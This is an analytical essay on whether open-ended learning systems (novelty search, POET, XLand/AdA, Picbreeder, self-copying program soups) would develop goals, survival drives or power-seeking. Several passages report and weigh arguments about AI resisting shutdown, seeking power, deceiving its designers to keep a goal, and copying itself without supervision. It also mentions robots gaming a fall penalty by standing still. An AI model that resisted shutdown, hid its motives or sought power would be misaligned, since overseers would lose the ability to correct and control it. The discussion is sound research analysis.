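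Some of those plans are dangerous. If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the agent survives $N$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With a 1 per cent risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent. Over unlimited time, the agent is certain either to be destroyed or to end up unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to a psychiatric hospital that takes away even patients' pens so that they cannot hurt themselves.

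Several known designs behave like this. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one, Inq, which is more likely to go on an exploratory expedition the more it expects to learn from it. Inq is meant to maximise reward, but exploring diverts it from that goal.

The theorem applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction, so the event "the agent kills everyone" is also certain either to happen or to become inaccessible. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the agent might do a great deal before it was destroyed. It therefore doesn't show that a very thorough explorer would remove itself before it became a threat.

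An agent that weighs risks properly need not behave this way. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with even odds that this date will never come. Early on, pressing the second button is a good gamble. But if the agent has tried it at step 100 and got nothing, it puts the chance that the button will ever give a reward at only 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first button, so the agent stops exploring for good.

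The theorem concerns agents that explore to gain reward, and an agent that valued discovery for itself could have good reason to be more careful. But both kinds of agent face a trade-off between exploring and surviving. To protect itself, an explorer must leave some options untried, because trying everything would eventually destroy it. The critics' argument therefore applies to a cautious explorer that plans ahead, while a reckless one endangers people in a different way.

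### Options as the thing an agent wants

In some designs, keeping options open is the agent's goal from the start. Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is the situation it observes afterwards, its empowerment is

$$\max_{p(A)} I(A;S'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities. When nothing happens by chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, one that can reach two has 1 bit, and one in a locked cell has none.

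Researchers use empowerment as an intrinsic drive, to give an agent something useful to do before it has a task. The agent learns to avoid dead ends and keep hold of tools. It has a direct reason to avoid shutdown, rather than an instrumental one, because shutdown would reduce its empowerment to zero. It is therefore a clear example of an agent that seeks power without any further goal, but it is hardly open-ended, because it maximises one fixed quantity. It might stay in a corridor with eight open doors and never go through any of them.

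The same measure can also make an agent helpful if the agent maximises it for someone else. Turner and colleagues cite research on games in which an agent that minimises a human player's empowerment becomes an adversary, while one that maximises it helps the player. An explorer with a drive to maximise people's empowerment would have a reason to preserve their options, but someone would have to build that drive into it.

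### Objections to instrumental convergence

Philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence even for agents with ordinary goals. Bales and colleagues report that Dmitri Gallow examined several of the supposed common means separately and found that some are plausibly useful for many goals while others are not. They reply that his negative results assume an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, which may not be true of real systems. The same reply weakens the theorems about "most" reward functions. For an explorer, it is better to ask directly whether survival helps with discovery. It clearly does if the agent cares about later discoveries.

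Bales and colleagues also discuss Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its successor's goals. That caution makes sense for an agent with a goal to protect, such as a paperclip maximiser, but an open-ended agent that expects its interests to change anyway would have less reason for it and might rebuild itself more readily. It might still object to people changing its code if the change would make it stop exploring.

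Goertzel has suggested that instrumental convergence seems plausible only because people imagine machines to be like themselves. The proofs by Turner and colleagues are a fair answer to this, since they are based on counting the options in an environment and assume nothing humanlike about the agent. They do not show how real systems behave, but Bales and colleagues cite a few early tests of this, published between 2020 and 2023. Tests on language models are of limited use for judging explorers, because developers train these models on objectives, first to predict text and then usually to earn high scores. If such a model resisted shutdown to finish a task, that would support the original argument about goals but would not show what an agent without a task would do.

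Katja Grace's objection is more useful to Stanley. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that "goal-directed" can describe anything from an ordinary thermostat to a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Only systems toward the mining-empire end of this range take every opportunity to gain control. A system could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for a better way to keep houses tidy. Grace also imagines AI systems that behave like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes plans and forecasts but never considers using nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains.

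An explorer might likewise behave like a curious person, without trying to maximise the number of discoveries it makes over its lifetime. It would do one interesting experiment today and another tomorrow, and never draw up the table with 0, 100 and 160 in it. This is probably the best defence of Stanley's view, because it doesn't require the agent to be short-sighted about its experiments. The agent could plan a particle accelerator ten years ahead because the accelerator interested it, without thinking about its own survival.

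The difficulty is that such an agent has to be inventive. Grace says that a machine made of fixed rules should not be expected to find "new and strange routes" to its goal, but an open-ended agent is meant to find new and strange things. An agent that can invent a new branch of chemistry can presumably notice that a shutdown next year would end its accelerator project. To have no interest in survival, it would have to be very creative about the world without being curious about its own prospects. People did not evolve with such a gap, but designers might be able to train one into a machine.

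Human scientists seek resources, but only to a limited extent. They apply for grants and object when a university closes their laboratory, but they rarely try to take money by force. This restraint comes partly from decency and having other things to do, and partly from knowing that they would fail.

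## Whether open-ended processes produce goal-directed agents

Evolution had no goal, and in Stanley's terms survival was only a constraint on it. Yet it produced animals that want food and safety for their own sake, including humans, who plan decades ahead, hoard more than they need and have surgery to postpone death. People fear death because ancestors who avoided danger left more descendants, not because people have worked out that they must be alive to finish a project.

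If AI development resembles evolution in this respect, step 1 of the risk argument could be true of the agents that an aimless process produces. Some might also value survival for its own sake, as animals do, even if they are short-sighted and have no reason to want it as a means to something else.

### How training could give an agent its own goal

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out an influential version of this worry in 2019, which they called learned optimisation. Training searches through possible neural networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may consist of habits, or it may work by comparing options and choosing the one that best serves some goal. In the second case, the training process and the network are both optimisers, and their goals may differ. Training scores only behaviour, so a network with the wrong goal can still score well if that goal leads to the right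 behaviour during training. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar because it led their ancestors to eat nourishing ripe fruit, but the same taste now leads them to fizzy drinks.

Open-ended training might make such networks more likely. It constantly supplies new tasks, and a machine that faces new tasks does better if it can work out what to do, whereas habits can be enough for one job in unchanging conditions. The machine still wouldn't need a lasting goal, since it could work out how to do each task without carrying a goal over to the next.

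Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would also make AIs selfish. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Natural selection needs only individuals that vary, differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and pass on their traits. He argues that AI systems meet these conditions, because they differ from one another and developers copy the features of successful ones. Selection usually favours selfishness, and altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between partners who can repay each other. Hendrycks doubts that AIs far more capable than people would have either reason to treat people well. He expects rival companies and governments to hand control to whichever agents win, and those agents to deceive people and seek power.

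### Breeding instead of natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Hendrycks's conclusion follows for blind selection, but when people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want.

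They define a population as domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. They judged that AI was still domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. AI development also differs from natural selection in that companies borrow ideas from one another, so there are no separate family lines, and engineers make large, deliberate changes, while changes in evolution are mostly small and accidental.

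Competition could still push companies toward dangerous systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can, and that its makers understand it less well. They point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. But they also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

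Boudry and Friederich argue convincingly against the claim that selection will make AIs selfish by default, but their argument does much less to show that AIs won't have goals. A sheepdog is obedient but still intensely goal-directed, because breeding changed its goals without removing them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, and they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. An AI bred to design profitable computer chips might resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from designing more.

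Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its real motives. They reply that only an AI that was already selfish would want to do this, so the argument risks being circular. But an AI that cared only about paperclips would also have a reason to hide its motives if it expected its designers to remove that goal. They add, correctly, that such deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations, though they admit that this would be little comfort in a catastrophe.

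Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Blind selection among such AIs could well produce the drives Hendrycks fears. Highly intelligent AIs might instead plan their own successors, and coding agents that rewrite their own code already do part of this work. Boudry and Friederich expect such planning to involve at least as much foresight as human breeding, but it would be guided by the AI's own aims.

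### Training data and the Moon

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects to the comparison with evolution. His essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* concerns a hypothesized sudden jump in ability that causes existing safety methods to fail. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate, he told Shapira that a system's abilities stay close to the data it learned from. An AI that writes moving poetry must have learned from something that separates good poems from bad ones, such as labelled examples or readers' reactions. People can interpret that information at least in part, so they can also influence what the AI learns to do.

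The mechanics of training support Pope in one respect, because they give a trainer much finer control over a network than evolution had over any person. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, and most of what the brain learns is lost when it dies. Ordinary neural-network training adjusts the connections that produce the behaviour, and can adjust them after every batch of examples.

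Shapira replied that an observer a million years ago could have said that fish were trained on swimming and beavers on building dams, and concluded that no species would go to the Moon. He also argued that human feedback stops working once people can't judge the output. For example, if an AI proposes a DNA sequence, approval from somebody who can't tell what it does is of little use as feedback.

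Open-ended training weakens Pope's reassurance, because a system that invents its own tasks also generates much of its own data, and people will examine only a small part of it. However, people may still write the rule that scores the system's behaviour, as they did in the best-known experiments.

### Walkers and their obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged robots to cross them. POET starts with one flat course and one robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It trains the robots in every round, and in some rounds it also creates new courses or tries robots trained on one course on another.

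1. **Mutation.** It chooses courses whose robots score at least 200 points, which usually means they reach the end. It makes up to 512 altered copies, with changes such as wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
2. **Filtering.** It tests a robot on each copy and discards courses where the score is below 50, which are too hard, or above 300, which are too easy. It gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
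3. **Pairing.** Each course it keeps gets its own robot, which starts with skills learned on an earlier course. The main runs kept at most 20 courses active, and the oldest made way for new ones.
4. **Training.** For each robot, POET tries 512 slightly different versions of the network and shifts the network toward those that score higher.
5. **Transfer.** From time to time it tries each robot on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

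Transfers had unplanned effects. On the flat course, one robot learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the standing robot back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the old crouching walk. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult category.

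No final course exists for POET to reach, but each robot's reward stays the same throughout. At every step, a robot that hasn't fallen receives

$$130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta(\text{body angle}) - 0.00035\,(\text{motor torque}),$$

where $\Delta x$ is how far it has moved forward. A fall costs 100 points. Robots trained directly on the hardest courses, without POET's stepping stones, often learned to stop in front of the first big obstacle and balance there until time ran out. They avoided the penalty for falling but didn't cross the course.

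An open-ended process doesn't have to train agents to maximise anything. Minimal criterion coevolution, a method that preceded POET, bred mazes and maze-solving programs together. A solver could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one solver solved it. Better performance gave no further advantage. The mazes kept getting more complex, but Wang and colleagues note that there was no pressure to master them, so they added optimisation in POET. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation. Designers who want capable agents therefore have a reason to train maximisers, even when the overall search has no fixed goal.

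POET's robots are still very different from the agent in the risk argument. Each robot's network has only two layers of 40 units between its sensors and its motors. Training selected the networks for earning reward, but that doesn't mean they want reward or could understand being switched off.

### Agents that receive a new goal for each task

DeepMind's XLand experiments, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), used more capable agents. Each task in XLand's simulated world combines a landscape, a set of players and a goal for each player. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay hidden. A player receives one point for every time step in which its goal is met, and training pushes it to collect as many points as possible. The training program changes the tasks in response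 to the agents' performance.

AdA, the DeepMind agent that kept acquiring unexpected skills for about a month, was trained in an extended version of XLand with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Most random tasks would be too easy or too hard to teach it much. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes two ways of finding useful ones. The first compares AdA's score on a task with the score of a player that does nothing, and accepts the task only if the two scores meet certain conditions, which can exclude tasks that the idle player wins.

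The second method keeps an archive of tasks ranked by estimated regret, the gap between the best possible score and AdA's score. A new task replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if its regret is higher. As AdA masters a task, the task's regret falls and it eventually drops out of the archive, so training keeps shifting to tasks AdA can't yet do well.

During training, AdA gets up to six attempts at a task and remembers what happened on earlier attempts. After training, it can enter an unfamiliar task, experiment to discover hidden rules, and improve its solution within minutes, without further changes to its network. Training has produced a system that does its own learning, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues described. The DeepMind researchers attribute this ability to AdA's memory and how the tasks were selected, as well as to the variety of tasks.

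AdA pursues goals much more flexibly than a POET robot does, but it has no lasting goal of its own. It receives a description of its goal with each task, and its memory resets before the next. Anyone who can write a goal in the right format can direct it, so it is a good example of what Turner and Tadepalli call a retargetable system. That makes it dangerous if someone gives it a harmful goal, but doesn't show that it would resist a new goal in order to keep an old one.

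People decided how to reward the agents in POET, XLand and AdA, so these systems can't show that open-ended search creates goals by itself. Wang and colleagues think a truly open-ended process would ultimately have to change the reward function as well as the obstacles. Nobody would then have written the goals the agents learned to pursue. The designers would be in much the same position as an imaginary experimenter who used evolution to reward reproduction and produced people who use birth control to prevent it.

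### Programs that began copying themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) studied programs that were not scored or rewarded. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. In each round the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, then split it and returned the halves to the soup. A program could overwrite itself or its partner.

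In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The figure was about 50 per cent in runs with no random mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. A lucky starting soup couldn't explain these takeovers, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had one in the first 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copying programs arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves.

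*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first study, qualified this explanation. The earlier experiments detected copying programs only after they had taken over, while the new ones tested individual programs directly. This allowed a comparison between the soup and randomly generated programs that did not interact.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before one could copy itself |
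|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup was better than blind chance at finding copying programs, but random generation did much better once Knierim and colleagues chose a suitable mix of bytes. They chose it knowing what copying programs need, so the comparison slightly favours random generation. Still, it shows that interaction isn't an especially good way to find a copying program in this system. A copying program does need interaction to spread, because it has to write itself over its neighbours.

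These experiments show that selection can begin without anybody defining success. Once a program copies itself, whatever copies well becomes common. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, several generations of copying programs replaced one another, and later ones used more robust methods. But in a language called SUBLEQ, no copying programs arose in billions of executions, though they spread if the researchers inserted one by hand. The shortest copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write for the original version of SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, much longer than the first ones in the other languages.

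A few instructions that copy themselves don't have a goal. Boudry and Friederich remark that one could describe a spaniel's genes as cleverly using floppy ears to manipulate breeders, but the description explains nothing. Neither study of the soup reports a program that plans. On Earth, it took billions of years to get from the first self-copying molecules to animals that plan, and the soup is evidence only about the beginning of that process.

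### Whether novelty is an objective

Someone might object that open-ended search does have an objective, which is novelty. Novelty search, for instance, scores candidates by how different they are and keeps the highest scorers, which seems like ordinary optimisation with an unusual target.

Suppose robots wander down a corridor, and a program scores them by where they stop. If the objective is to stop at 12 metres, a robot that stops at 10 is two metres short, however long the search has been running. A simple novelty score is instead the distance from the robot's stopping point $x$ to the nearest one in the archive $A$:

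$$N(x,A)=\min_{a\in A}|x-a|.$$

Each robot's score is its distance from the nearest point where an earlier robot stopped. If earlier robots stopped at 0 and 10 metres, a robot that stops at 4 metres scores 4 and one that stops at 25 metres scores 15. The program keeps the second robot and adds 25 to the archive, so the next robot to stop there scores 0.

Both searches keep the candidates that score well, and the rule for calculating novelty is as fixed as the target at 12 metres. Either search can also reward something its designer didn't want. But a stopping point becomes less novel each time a robot stops there, so none stays the most novel, and nobody can specify in advance which robot novelty search should find. Novelty is therefore a standard of selection, but not an objective in the sense of a stated target.

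One could still fairly say that the search has the fixed aim of covering as much of the corridor as possible, and predict from this that robots will eventually stop all along it. In a search through all possible machines, the same description would be almost no help in predicting which machines will appear or what they will do.

Which description is right makes little difference to the agents that a search produces. POET uses novelty to help choose its obstacle courses, but if it chose them at random, the robots would still earn points for moving forward. The robot that stopped at 25 metres survived because it was different, but it has no preference for being different and might stop at 25 metres every time. It matters more when a single agent receives novelty as its own reward throughout its life. That agent might learn to want novelty for its own sake, as a final goal.

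## Experiments on searching for novelty instead of a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 to help programs that got stuck on the way to a goal. Novelty search and the picture-breeding website Picbreeder provide much of the experimental evidence for Stanley's claim that pursuing an ambitious objective can keep people from achieving it.

### Scores that lead to dead ends

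*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end, to illustrate the difficulty. The obvious way to get free is to pull your fingers apart, but you have to push them together first. A program that scored each attempt by how far apart the fingers were would discard the move that works. Researchers call an objective deceptive if its score rises as a search heads into a dead end.

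A maze can be deceptive in the same way. Suppose a program breeds robots to reach the far side of a maze and scores each one by how close to the goal it stops. If only a wall separates a dead end from the goal, robots that drive into the dead end score well. The real route first leads away from the goal, so robots that take only its first turns score badly and leave no offspring.

One common remedy is to train the robots on a series of easier tasks. This requires someone to know in advance which tasks lead to the goal, and nobody knows that for a really hard problem.

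### How novelty search works

Novelty search ignores the goal while it selects robots. In each round it does the following.

1. It runs each candidate, for example by letting a robot drive around the maze for a fixed time.
2. It describes the candidate's behaviour in numbers, such as the coordinates of the point where the robot stopped.
3. It compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were unusually novel when they appeared. The candidate's score is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours.
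4. It breeds from the candidates with the highest scores, making small random changes, and adds any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold to the archive.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour. The corridor example in the previous section was the simplest case, with $k=1$.

Suppose $k=2$ and distance means squared straight-line distance, as in the maze experiments. Three earlier robots stopped at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A new robot stops at $(1,1)$. Its two nearest neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1, so its novelty score is 1. Another new robot stops at $(3,4)$, where the squared distances to the earlier robots are 25, 20 and 18. The two smallest average 19, so this robot scores higher and the program breeds from it. If the goal were at $(1,2)$, behind a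 wall, a program that rewarded closeness to the goal would have chosen the robot at $(1,1)$.

As in the corridor, the reward fades with repetition. Once the archive contains $(3,4)$, the next robot to stop there scores only 9.

### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on two mazes, the second much more deceptive than the first. Neural networks steered the robots. An algorithm called NEAT bred these networks, starting with tiny ones and gradually adding neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three kinds of reward and kept everything else the same: closeness to the goal, novelty of the stopping point, and a random number. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

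| Reward | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random number | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, scoring robots by closeness worked no better than scoring them at random. NEAT had solved that maze 39 times with a different reward, so the problem was the closeness score rather than NEAT or the robots.

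Lehman and Stanley built the mazes to be deceptive, so this result doesn't show how often real problems are deceptive. Their second experiment is more informative on that point because the difficulty came from the problem itself. They bred networks to control a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. One search rewarded the distance walked in 15 seconds. The other recorded the robot's position every second and rewarded paths unlike earlier ones, so a new way of falling over could score as well as a good walk.

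Over 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and the best walked 13.7 metres. The robots from the search that rewarded distance averaged 2.88 metres, and the best walked 6.8 metres. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. These robots lunged or toppled a fair distance, and learning to step properly would have meant covering less ground at first.

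Four metres in 15 seconds is still slow. Novelty was also a helpful reward for walking in particular, because a robot can fall over near the start in only a limited number of ways. Once earlier robots have tried them, a new robot has to stay upright and move away from the start to do something different.

The maze result did not depend on NEAT. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated it in 2009 with another evolutionary algorithm, and that rewarding novelty alone again found solutions fastest. The evidence on walking is less consistent. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student's course paper, novelty search did much worse than rewarding performance in every experiment. The student warned that the results might not be conclusive. Such a small project can't overturn the 50 careful runs behind the first walking result, but it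 is a reason not to treat that result as typical.

### Which differences count

How well novelty search works depends on how the experimenter chooses to describe a candidate's behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions in the harder maze. Recording a robot's position 200 times instead of once made little difference. Recording only which of 16 large squares it stopped in made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. When they rewarded novelty only in a robot's distance from the goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot on the right route could look the same as one in a dead end.

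Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where a robot stopped, because success in a maze depends on where the robot ends up. Novelty search had no reward for reaching the goal, but it benefited from their knowledge of what kind of goal it was. Someone searching for a new medicine would have to choose among countless ways in which molecules differ, and might not know which of them matter.

The method also needs a limited range of possible behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder maze, robots could wander into empty space and be rewarded for novelty by stopping anywhere new. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Searching by closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2.

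Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tested a task with many more possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance. Gomes (2013) applied novelty search to swarms of robots and also warns that much of the search may go to behaviour that is new but useless.

A theoretical result helps to explain these failures. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, analysed what the method does in the long run. As Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) summarise it, novelty search tends toward sampling the space of behaviours uniformly. Trying networks at random gives a very different result, since most random networks make a walking robot fall over. But uniform sampling produces the desired behaviour no more often than any other. If robots can stop in 100 distinguishable places and one is the goal, about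 one robot in 100 will eventually stop there, or about one in a million if there are a million such places.

These figures depend on how many kinds of behaviour the candidates can readily produce, which is not the same as how many numbers describe each behaviour. The enclosed maze could still be solved when 200 positions were recorded, because its walls, and perhaps the simplicity of NEAT's early networks, ruled out most conceivable paths. With two walls missing, even a description using only two coordinates allowed too many behaviours to search.

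The search may do more than cover the space evenly. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that after it has reached every part of the space, it still favours candidates whose offspring behave in varied ways, which would be useful for further breeding.

### Adding quality back

Many researchers responded to these limits by rewarding novelty and performance together. In *Novelty-Based Multiobjectivization*, Mouret (2011) argues that giving up the performance objective may be too radical in many contexts. His method treats novelty and performance as separate goals, so a candidate can survive by doing well on either. Cuccu and Gomez also used novelty to keep an ordinary search for performance varied. Lehman and Stanley report that in Mouret's earlier maze study, combining novelty and performance took longer than using novelty alone but brought robots closer to the exact target.

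MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines novelty and quality differently. It divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. Suppose the cells are patches of floor in a maze and robots are judged by how little energy they use. The first robot to stop in a patch is kept even if it wasted energy. A later robot that stops there replaces it only if it used less. Robots compete only with others that stopped in the same patch, so an efficient robot at a dead end can't displace a wasteful one on the right route.

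Researchers call such methods quality-diversity algorithms. They also allow lucky finds that a single objective rules out, because the offspring of a robot from one cell may be the best yet in another. POET's transfers between obstacle courses work in a similar way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites MAP-Elites, POET and several other methods as evidence that this kind of goal-switching improves performance and yields solutions that are both good and varied. Kumar's three co-authors, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, helped invent many of these methods.

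The success of methods that combine novelty with quality supports part of Stanley's case, that a search does better if it keeps stepping stones that look bad when judged by the final goal. But these methods still measure quality, and most need a person to define it. They still have objectives, though they no longer rank every candidate on one scale.

### Breeding the same pictures twice

Picbreeder, which Secretan and colleagues described in 2008, used people's interests instead of a novelty score to guide the search. It altered its networks with NEAT and showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time. One line of descent passed through a crescent, a doughnut and a dish before reaching a convincing skull after 74 generations.

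Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether NEAT could evolve such pictures again when they were set as targets. They took six Picbreeder images and replaced the human visitors with a program that scored each picture by its resemblance to the target. They used ten times as many pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations, and ran the search 20 times for each image.

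| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations when matched | Connections: original / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 / 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 / 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | none | – | 12 / – |
| Butterfly | 90 | none | – | 75 / – |
| Skull | 74 | none | – | 57 / – |

NEAT could clearly produce all six images, since it had done so before. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the objective. Early ancestors of the eye image look nothing like an eye, so a program that measured resemblance more accurately would have discarded them more reliably. When the search did succeed, it fixed one part of the picture at a time, which left networks much larger than the originals.

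The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the Picbreeder visitors were not trying to produce that skull. If they had bred a convincing teapot instead, Woolley and Stanley could have used that as the target. Finding any one of a huge number of recognisable pictures is much easier than finding a particular one. Woolley and Stanley say that it is virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch, and that visitors who come wanting a specific picture often find the site frustrating.

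They reply that the important result is Picbreeder's steady supply of interesting pictures rather than any single picture. That is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. The experiment is good evidence that people who follow their interests will find something worth having. It is little help to someone who needs a specific thing, such as a malaria vaccine.

A search with an objective can reproduce the skull. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, produced the near-identical copy that Stanley has compared with the original. Kumar and colleagues first had to rearrange the Picbreeder network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original's irregular connections. But a different method did reach the target that NEAT missed in all 20 runs, so the failure in 2011 came from the combination of that target with NEAT's kind of search.

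### Two ways of drawing a skull

This success led to the current argument against objectives, which concerns how a network is organised inside. Kumar and colleagues call a network's representation *unified* if it encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and *fractured* if it encodes the same regularity separately in several places. They call it *factored* if it keeps independent features separate, and *entangled* if it mixes them. They propose that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations even when the network's output is perfect.

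A network that computes the distance of a number from zero makes a simple example. A unified version could be

$$y = k\,\bigl(\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)\bigr),$$

where changing $k$ changes the slope on both sides of zero at once. A fractured version could use one slope for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. Both draw the same V if all the slopes are 1, but somebody who wanted a steeper V would have to correct the second network twice. The networks would be entangled as well if a correction to one side also bent the other.

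In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the rest. In the trained copy, the two sides do not match until the final layer. This may be why changing one connection could open the Picbreeder skull's mouth but only disfigured the copy.

Kumar and colleagues think language models might have the same fault. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell why from anecdotes like these. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single method of adding, in which case more data solved the problem, or may just have learned enough separate tricks to cover both cases.

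It is also unclear whether the lack of an objective made the Picbreeder networks tidy. Other possible reasons are that NEAT started with very small networks and that people, who tend to like symmetry, chose it early. Woolley and Stanley's experiment is slight evidence against NEAT being the whole explanation, because NEAT produced bloated networks when it had a target. But that experiment also removed the people. Separating the two effects would require comparing people breeding toward a target with people breeding freely, or a program searching for novelty with the same program searching for a picture. The maze experiments come close to the second comparison. Novelty search solved the easier maze with networks averaging about 25 connections, against 67 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal, although a small network isn't necessarily well organised.

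Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. If the hypothesis is right, a unified network should lose less, because a change in one place carries over sensibly to the rest. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks to open and close the skull's mouth 30 times, using only the pixels around the mouth, and measured the damage to the rest of the face. They did the same with changes to a butterfly and an apple. The Picbreeder networks showed less damage than ordinary trained networks on all four tasks.

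Several controls make this more convincing. Every kind of network deteriorated badly when the new task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, which breaks the skull's symmetry. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more. Most of the target pictures were made by altering a Picbreeder network, which might have given it an unfair advantage, so Lehman and Stanley also made two new ones with an image-editing program. On these, the Picbreeder network changed more at first and held up better only in the long run, and they say that other targets they tried worked less well.

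These results are good evidence that organisation matters in small networks, though they come from two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. They do not show that good organisation requires a search without objectives. When Lehman and Stanley trained ordinary networks with an extra penalty for treating the two sides of the butterfly differently, forgetting fell by 47 per cent. The penalty, which is itself an objective, worked because they knew which regularity to ask for. They say that finding such regularities automatically is still an unsolved problem, and they cite three other projects from 2026 that try to get unified representations from gradient descent.

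### From mazes to a law of discovery

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for guiding a search. The experiments fit this pattern. Closeness to the goal was a usable guide in the easier maze but useless in the harder one, and resemblance to the target worked for a crescent but not for a skull.

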